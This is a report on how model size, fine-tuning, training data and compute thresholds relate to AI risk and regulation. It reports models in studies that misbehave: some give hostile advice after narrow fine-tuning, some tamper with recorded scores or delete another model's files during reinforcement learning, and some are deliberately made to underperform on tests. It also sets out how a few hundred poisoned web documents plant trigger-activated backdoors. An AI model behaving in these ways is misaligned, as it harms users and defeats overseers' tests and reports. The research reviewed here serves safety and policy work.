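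The evidence links small models mainly to the frequent harms. The clearest case is DeepNude, whose original version used a lightweight image model. People downloaded it over 95,000 times in the first week, and clones of it are still used for sexual extortion. The link to fraud is weaker. Puri cites FBI figures of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023, but investigators rarely find out which model a criminal used, or whether they used one. Better models also don't automatically lead to more victims. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although three months is a short time and such polls miss attacks on companies.

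The evidence suggests that, among general-purpose models, those from the largest developers pose the greatest risk of catastrophic harm. NTI reports that in April 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI judged that their newest models could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but couldn't match expert help in developing a new catastrophic weapon. If that is right, smaller general-purpose models from the same period very probably couldn't match it either. Puri suggests that designing a deadly pathogen might take very little compute, but none of the simulations covers this. The specialised biological tools are the strongest reason to take the suggestion seriously, though for now they are useful mostly to people who already have expertise and a laboratory.

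The link between catastrophic harm and large models may not last. If small models continue to trail frontier models by less than a year, a version of any catastrophic ability that a frontier model gains could soon run on gaming computers. In software, defenders can use the delay to find and repair flaws. Biological vulnerabilities can't be repaired as easily, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a much better model could reliably find a cure for what a weaker one had helped to make. This makes physical barriers more valuable. A US Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders and verify customers' identities. These checks would apply whether the customer used a frontier model, a small one or none, but screening will have to improve as design tools do.

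## How fine-tuning and training data change dangerous behaviour

In experiments, changing only the training data, and not the model's size, has made a polite assistant hostile and kept a model from learning dangerous biology.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues found the best-known example by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model then became hostile in conversations unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. The term "emergent misalignment" now covers any case in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated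 ones.

The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight test questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions after testing, because the answers were interesting. The fairer figure is 6 percent, the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance.

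Betley and colleagues also trained control models. One learned from similar requests answered with secure code, and it didn't become misaligned. Another learned from the insecure code, but the users in its training data had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and it didn't become misaligned either. So the flaws in the code weren't enough to cause misalignment, and it mattered whether the answers looked like an attempt to harm the user. All these models started from the same GPT-4o, so size can't explain the differences.

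Edward Turner and colleagues then produced the effect in much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports instead of code. Up to 40 percent of the resulting answers were misaligned, and 99 percent were coherent, so the fine-tuning hadn't just broken the models. The effect appeared in models ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. A model therefore doesn't have to be large to become misaligned in this way, but large models could still be more susceptible.

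### Two studies that disagree about size

Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a trend in GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, and did everything twice with different random seeds. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished that one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers measured emergent misalignment as the gap in scores between the secure and insecure versions.

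This gap grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.67. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect in both runs. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they tested became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

However, the trend for code is based on very few models, and GPT-4o's place in it is based on an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. The trend also depends on counting all the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so if only these active parameters were counted, the largest open model in the study would be Llama 3.1 70B, which showed a significant effect in only one of its two runs.

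Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and toxic language. They left out test questions on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, because a model trained on bad medical advice is bound to give more of it. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure of susceptibility is

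$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

Δ is the share of the possible deterioration that happened. If a behaviour rises from 20 percent of answers to 60 percent, it has risen 40 points out of a possible 80, so its Δ is 0.5. The table gives the average Δ for each model, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Parameters | Average susceptibility (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.24 |
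| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.22 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.31 |

The rank correlation between size and susceptibility in this table is about −0.1, which is no trend. Susceptibility doesn't clearly rise with size within a family either. The two Gemma 3 models are tied, and the larger Qwen3 model was slightly less susceptible than the smaller one. The two extreme results are both doubtful. Ministral's scores on ordinary ability tests fell by nearly 7 percentage points, so some of its bad answers may have come from incompetence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method changed only part of the model.

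These results don't refute Schreiber and Goldstein, because all eight models have 70 billion parameters or fewer and the strongest evidence for a size effect comes from models with more than 200 billion. Together, the two studies suggest that size is a poor predictor of susceptibility among small and medium models. Very large models may be more susceptible, but too few have been tested to be sure.

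The length of the fine-tuning can matter as much as the choice of model. After 8 of its 40 training steps, one DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill and showed no significant misalignment, but by the end it was badly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90 percent of the skill. OpenAI doesn't let customers stop GPT-4o's training partway, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut its learning rate to 3 percent of the default. The lower rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all the skill. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly finds that misalignment usually rises as a model fits its fine-tuning data more closely.

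Early stopping didn't work for medical advice. Misalignment appeared early in that training, and no model kept 90 percent of the skill without it.

### Why narrow training spreads

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned to imitate in pre-training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they named the "toxic persona". Quotations from morally dubious characters activated it most strongly, and artificially increasing it pushed the original model towards misalignment.

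Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single pattern could make as many as 62 percent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, or bring a misaligned model nearly back to normal. They then searched a million web pages from a pre-training collection for text that activated these patterns, and found many stories about villains and domination.

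*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that fine-tuning wears away the alignment a model got from earlier post-training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that behaved best at the start deteriorated most, which fits this idea, but they warn that those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation. They recorded how a model represented 822 test prompts internally before any harmful fine-tuning, and measured how far each prompt lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This pattern didn't appear when they instead told a model to play an evil character.

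They also converted datasets between advice and code, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment. This may be why insecure code affected so few of Schreiber and Goldstein's models while medical advice affected all of them, since most test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks. It would also explain how Turner and colleagues got such strong effects from small models.

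The two explanations might be partly compatible, because a model could represent villainous characters and still imitate them mainly on prompts close to its fine-tuning data. But one result from Li and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a single general persona. When they took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model behaved worse.

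### Models that never read the dangerous texts

Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it already knows. A developer can change the knowledge itself by removing texts from the training data before pre-training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with several models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models had the same design and were each trained on 550 billion tokens, but some were trained on the full collection of texts and others on a version without the documents most relevant to biological weapons.

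The strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, which removed about 8 percent of the pre-training documents. A less strict version, also tried in the last stage of training, used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are related to biological threats but not hazardous themselves. A model can score 46 percent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. On that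 version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Without tampering, the two methods worked about equally well. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while leaving the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

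That attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so a determined group could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly hazardous material would require rarer expertise.

The filter failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A filtered model with web search could therefore look up what was removed from its training data. But the user could also search without the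 model, so the model may add less danger than you would expect from its score.

Filtering training data seems to work much better for removing dangerous knowledge than for removing bad tendencies. Other teams have removed toxic text and sometimes ended up with models that were easier to trick into bad behaviour, so a developer can't count on filtering to remove a bad tendency. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a dangerous technique depends on precise facts found in relatively few documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any special knowledge.

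### Would filtering work on a frontier model?

Each of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train (by the rule C = 6ND), roughly 1/40,000 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published a comparable experiment near GPT-6 Astra's scale, so the best evidence about models that large comes from trends among smaller ones.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. The filter had a greater effect on larger models. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth.

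That is encouraging, but larger models also needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter, or from a handful that a user supplies.

The largest model in *DETER* (2026), with about a billion parameters, was trained on data with medical texts filtered out. It then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. By contrast, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. The results may differ because *DETER* measured how well the model predicted medical prose, which is probably much easier to relearn than the answers to specialist questions.

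In their review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a test on larger models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, in which filtering the training data was ineffective. The filter used may have been at fault, since results seem to depend a lot on the details. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

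Filtering may therefore remain useful in larger models, but there is no good reason to expect *Deep Ignorance*'s results to carry over unchanged. Filtering failed to stop the model from using dangerous information in documents it found, and a frontier model is better at using such documents. Filtering may suit specialised models better. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that some developers of biological models already filter their training data. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

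### A few hundred poisoned documents

Developers don't fully control their training data, because much of it comes from the public web. Someone could publish pages designed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models are trained on more text, so under that assumption they would be harder to poison.

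Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack was nearly constant across the model sizes they tested. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally.

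Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. If success depended on the percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and this made little difference either.

Researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples that taught it to comply when a trigger phrase was present. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

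So by this measure, a larger model was neither harder nor easier to poison. An attacker still benefits from scale, because a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to pick up 250 malicious pages. The results are limited, though, because producing gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour to plant and frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. When the team trained a different model to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

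### Do bad tendencies grow with size?

At least one unwanted tendency does increase steadily with size. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studied models that train repeatedly on their own answers. In self-distillation, a model answers a question with extra information in the prompt, then learns to give similar answers without it. In this test, the extra information was only a fixed cue, the word "Excellent", but the prompts were harmful requests. Across six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, misalignment increased more in larger models.

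The suggested reason is that larger models respond more strongly to what is in the prompt, so the cue changes their answers more and gives them more to learn from. But the smaller models complied with more harmful requests to begin with, and the smallest one improved slightly. The study measured the increase, so the larger models did not necessarily end up worse.

*The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models during reinforcement learning and found no such trend. It gave them ordinary programming problems and checked whether their code also did something harmful, such as changing a recorded score or deleting another model's files. Some system prompts told the model to do this and others hinted at it. The rest only described a situation that might lead to harmful behaviour, for example that the model's developers might abandon it if it scored badly. The table gives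 the percentage of situations in which harmful behaviour appeared at least once during training.

| Model | Direct instruction | Hint | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 68.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.2 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 20.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 |

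The three Qwen3 models without reasoning showed no consistent trend with size when they had only background information. But the 14-billion-parameter model followed harmful instructions and hints more often than the two smaller models, perhaps partly because it was better at carrying them out.

Models of the same size differed much more. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct misbehaved in 74.4 percent of the background-only situations and Qwen3-8B in 21.7 percent. DeepSeek's Llama-based model misbehaved in 27.5 percent, although it shares its pre-training with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Meta's raw model on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B cut its rate to 5.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues tested each reasoning model only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

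## Training compute as a legal trigger

The main laws on advanced AI select models by the compute used to train them, even though two models of the same size can behave very differently. When a model passes a compute threshold, its developer takes on duties, such as telling a regulator about the model or testing it for dangerous abilities. None of these laws bans a model for passing a threshold.

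### Four laws and what they count

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government about any model they had trained, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Developers also had to describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above 10²⁶, so the general threshold was aimed at future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

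The EU AI Act has a lower threshold and a more flexible rule. Once a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It also has to evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. But a developer can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria that include its parameter count, its training data and its number of users. EU law can therefore cover a small model that is as dangerous as a large one, but the Commission might have to discover such a model for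 itself, because compute is the only clear-cut trigger for notifying it.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, again set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The law targets catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these include a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, and evading its developer's control.

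Before its 2026 amendments, New York's RAISE Act covered a model only if its training took both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute, or if it was distilled from such a model at a compute cost of over $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the Act into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California's definition doesn't mention distillation.

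| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU and California both count more than pre-training compute. An explanatory passage in the EU Act includes fine-tuning before release and the generation of synthetic training data. California's total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A company that adapts someone else's model is usually not subject to the EU's duties for developers. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's 2025 guidelines apply those duties only when the changes use more than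 a third of the original training compute, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute. Many companies fine-tune the same model, so recounting compute for each version would have created a lot of work for almost no change in the total. That advice is less suitable now because reinforcement learning takes a much larger share of some developers' compute than it used to.

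### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler start from the problem that a regulator wants to look closely at the few models that might be dangerous but can't examine every model. The best evidence comes from tests, but these are expensive and can be run only once a model exists. The regulator therefore needs a cheap way to decide which models to examine.

They argue that compute suits this job better than anything else available. It correlates with capability, as the study of 809 models also found. A developer can calculate it from the planned model size and data before training begins, which lets a government require good security while the model is still in training. It is also hard to game. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test without making it less useful, but cutting compute while using the same methods produces a worse model.

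Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company knows roughly how much computation a customer has used without seeing the customer's code or data. Caputo (2025) adds that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, so regulators can see which companies are preparing one and roughly predict what the new model will be able to do.

Compute costs money, so a threshold mostly spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

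They want compute to be used only for this first sorting. Models above the threshold would then undergo capability tests and risk assessments, which would determine the safeguards each model needs. A developer that had taken precautions, such as extra security, could drop them if the tests showed the model was harmless. Regulators in other fields already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency studies a site in detail only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although a platform's size doesn't prove that it does any harm.

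Under Heim and Koessler's plan, most AI rules wouldn't depend on compute. A biased hiring program is unfair whether it has a million parameters or a trillion, so they would regulate its use directly.

### Hooker's objections

Hooker doubts that compute tracks risk well enough even for the first stage. As methods improve, developers can achieve more with the same compute, so a threshold that made sense for one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

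Setting a threshold also requires knowing roughly how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous ability. Scaling laws can't provide that estimate, because they reliably predict only loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Hooker grants that some skills improve steadily, such as code generation, which follows a predictable trend across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have improved erratically. Neither the US nor the EU explained why it chose its particular number.

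Hooker's third complaint is that the laws didn't specify how to count FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek V3, counting only the active parameters puts training compute below the EU threshold, while counting all of them puts it well above. A literal count of operations gives the lower figure, but Hooker would include every expert because the model's final performance depends on them all.

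Heim and Koessler reply that the details of measurement aren't critical while training compute grows fourfold a year. That is reasonable for an error of 20 or 30 percent, but the two counts for DeepSeek V3 differ by a factor of 18, or about two years of growth at that rate. The Commission has since published methods for estimating compute, so the complaint is weaker in the EU than it was in 2024.

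Many products also combine several models, or give one model tools and let it call other models. Hooker points out that such a system could be risky even if each model in it falls below the threshold.

The US order's biological threshold was too strict for some models and too lenient for others. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold but was not clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. The general threshold, which was 1,000 times higher, would then apply even if the model had learned just as much biology.

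### What the thresholds miss

Suppose a company trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens, or 5,000 tokens per parameter. The usual rule gives

$$C = 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 1.92 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about a fifth of the EU threshold and a fiftieth of California's. The table shows how much text the company would need to reach each threshold with a model of this size.

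| Threshold | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 10²³ (revoked US order, biological data only) | 2.1 trillion |
| 10²⁵ (EU) | 208 trillion |
| 10²⁶ (California and New York) | 2,083 trillion |

Even Llama-3 8B was trained on only 15 trillion tokens, so a model this small is very unlikely to reach the EU's compute threshold through pre-training. That isn't a flaw in the law if the model is harmless, as it may well be when training ends. But people can make it more capable afterwards with little or no change to its official compute count.

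Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can raise performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If this model gained that much, it would perform like one trained with 9.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range almost entirely above the EU threshold. The estimates date from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length.

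Inference compute can help even more when answers are easy to check. If the model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give it a 99.4 percent chance of solving it at least once. At 10,000 tokens each, they take 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of what training took. None of this computation counts towards a training threshold.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that extra inference compute could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". But gains from more inference tend to level off until researchers find better ways to use it, so someone running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it. A law could try to count inference compute, but the total would depend on how each customer used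 the model, which the developer can't know in advance.

Distillation leaves a similar gap. Suppose the company replaces 1 trillion of its 40 trillion tokens with text generated by a teacher model that has 200 billion active parameters and took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Generating the text takes 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹², or 4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the EU counts this as synthetic data generation, the student's total rises to 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still under a quarter of the threshold. That total excludes the teacher's own training, which took nearly 90 times as much compute.

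New York's original rule on distilled models probably would not have covered this student either. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.6 million, well below the $5 million minimum. The teacher's developer would still have duties for the teacher, but a different company could own the student and have no duties.

### False alarms and missed models

Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker on a lot, although they write that her essay "lacks nuance". Both sides call compute a crude proxy for risk and think it shouldn't by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. Both want regulators to standardise how compute is counted and to revise the thresholds. Hooker also accepts some of compute's advantages, including that the count doesn't depend on the hardware and that cloud companies could help verify it.

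They differ over how much the filter's mistakes matter. Heim and Koessler think false alarms, meaning harmless models above the threshold, matter little, provided the first duties are light and developers can get out of them later. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point about a duty to register large models with the government, where a mistake usually means that a company does unnecessary paperwork.

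This defence works better for registration than for the EU's duties, which include evaluating the model and reducing its risks. Hooker also argues that false alarms affect some developers more than others. A model that covers many languages tends to need extra compute for each one, so a single threshold could penalise developers for serving speakers of smaller languages. The number of false alarms could also grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 will have passed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with more models crossing each threshold every year. Regulators may not have the staff to examine them all.

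Missed models are the harder problem, because second-stage tests can clear a harmless model that the threshold selected but can't find a dangerous one that it missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 50 models, including 16 of the dangerous ones, and the tests identify three quarters of those, or 12. Testing all 1,000 models would have found 15, but at 20 times the cost, so the threshold is worth using. If small models then improve until the threshold selects only 8 of the 20 dangerous models, the same tests will find 6 and the regulator will miss the other 14.

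Hooker thinks this is already happening, since the thresholds exclude almost every model in use, including models that cause harm today. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models are risky but would leave them mostly to other rules. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. Their position is convincing for catastrophic risks as long as these appear first in the models trained with the most compute. It is much less convincing for fraud and fake images, which small models can already be used for, but the US and EU thresholds weren't designed to stop those.

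### Thresholds that move

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a percentile, so that regulators examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models. Similarly, the EU sets its poverty line at 60 percent of median income, so the line rises as people get richer. Hooker would also rank models by an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for specific dangers and a general performance score. Regulators could compare biological models with one another instead of with chatbots, and change the index as their concerns changed.

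An index would catch some models that a compute threshold misses, including a small distilled model with excellent test scores. But it gives up the main advantage of compute, since nobody can score a model before training it. Developers also wouldn't know whether a model was in the top 10 percent until they saw what everyone else had released. The size of that group also depends on what counts as a separate model. If people upload thousands of fine-tuned copies of weak models, the regulator has to examine more models, although none has become more dangerous. In a year when most new models were dangerous, a fixed share would be too small.

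Heim and Koessler mention another moving threshold, set at a tenth of the training compute of the largest model. Based on the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, it would now be about 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a threshold rises as the largest training runs grow, even though better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

If a regulator instead wanted to keep covering the same level of capability, it would have to divide the threshold by the yearly gain in efficiency, g, for each year that passed:

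$$T(t) = \frac{T_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

If the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP set in October 2023 had been divided by 3.5 each year, the annual gain implied by the study of 809 models, it would have fallen to 2.3 × 10²⁴ after three years. With a sixfold annual gain, it would have fallen to 4.6 × 10²³. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example, trained with 1.92 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be below the first of these thresholds but above the second. Researchers' estimates of the annual gain differ by more than these two rates do, so the calculation is too uncertain to write into a law.

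Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise compute thresholds as well as lower them. Without an increase, more small companies and universities would become subject to the legal duties as training becomes more efficient and chips get cheaper. Society may also become better at coping with a given ability, for instance by repairing the software flaws that models can find. Heim and Koessler would leave the choice to regulators, with a review at least every few months.

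By December 2026 there was good evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP had become too high to cover every frontier model. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who also worked on the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish said relying on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, outside the rules. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that McCandlish's compute figure includes post-training. A reply to that post points out that Mythos Preview and the Fable models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, since McCandlish said only "most".

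Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower figure. In October, he wrote that a draft federal bill using it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also argues big companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. The EconoTimes article puts leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP, which fits the estimate for GPT-6 Astra but not the estimates for most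 Claude models.

The worry about cost has some basis. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If that has continued, 10²⁵ FLOP now costs around $3 million, which many start-ups can afford. Limiting the rule to large developers would protect start-ups, but it would also exempt any dangerous model that a start-up built.

### Testing the model or regulating the developer

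An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Capability tests track risk much more closely than compute does, and they would identify a small model that distillation or fine-tuning had made dangerous. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider models' actual abilities and how much AI is speeding up research.

But a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A regulator that tested GPT-5.4 on the FreeBSD flaw with a plain prompt instead of AISLE's scanner would have underestimated the model. Developers can also choose tests that suit them or deliberately make a model underperform. Few governments have the expertise to check the results, and the tests come too late to protect a model from theft during training. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler keep tests for the second stage, when the regulator has fewer models to examine and can examine them properly.

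Some researchers at AI companies are considering pre-training loss as a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and pass each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss has an advantage over compute because it improves when a developer finds a better pre-training method, even if compute stays the same. However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A model has the same pre-training loss before and after it learns to reason, so a limit based only on loss would have missed much of the progress since 2024.

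Another option is to regulate the developer. California and New York already do this in part, placing the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". California defines these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Revenue is easy to check and hard to hide, and a large company can afford to comply. A rule based on the developer could also cover work that a single model's compute count leaves out, such as the experiments that reduced the compute needed for GPT-5's final training run.

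In both states, though, developer size is a condition added to the compute threshold, so it narrows the set of companies with the heaviest duties and doesn't bring in any models that the threshold missed. A law could instead cover every model from a large developer, regardless of compute, but it would then need another way to separate the company's frontier models from simple ones such as spam filters.

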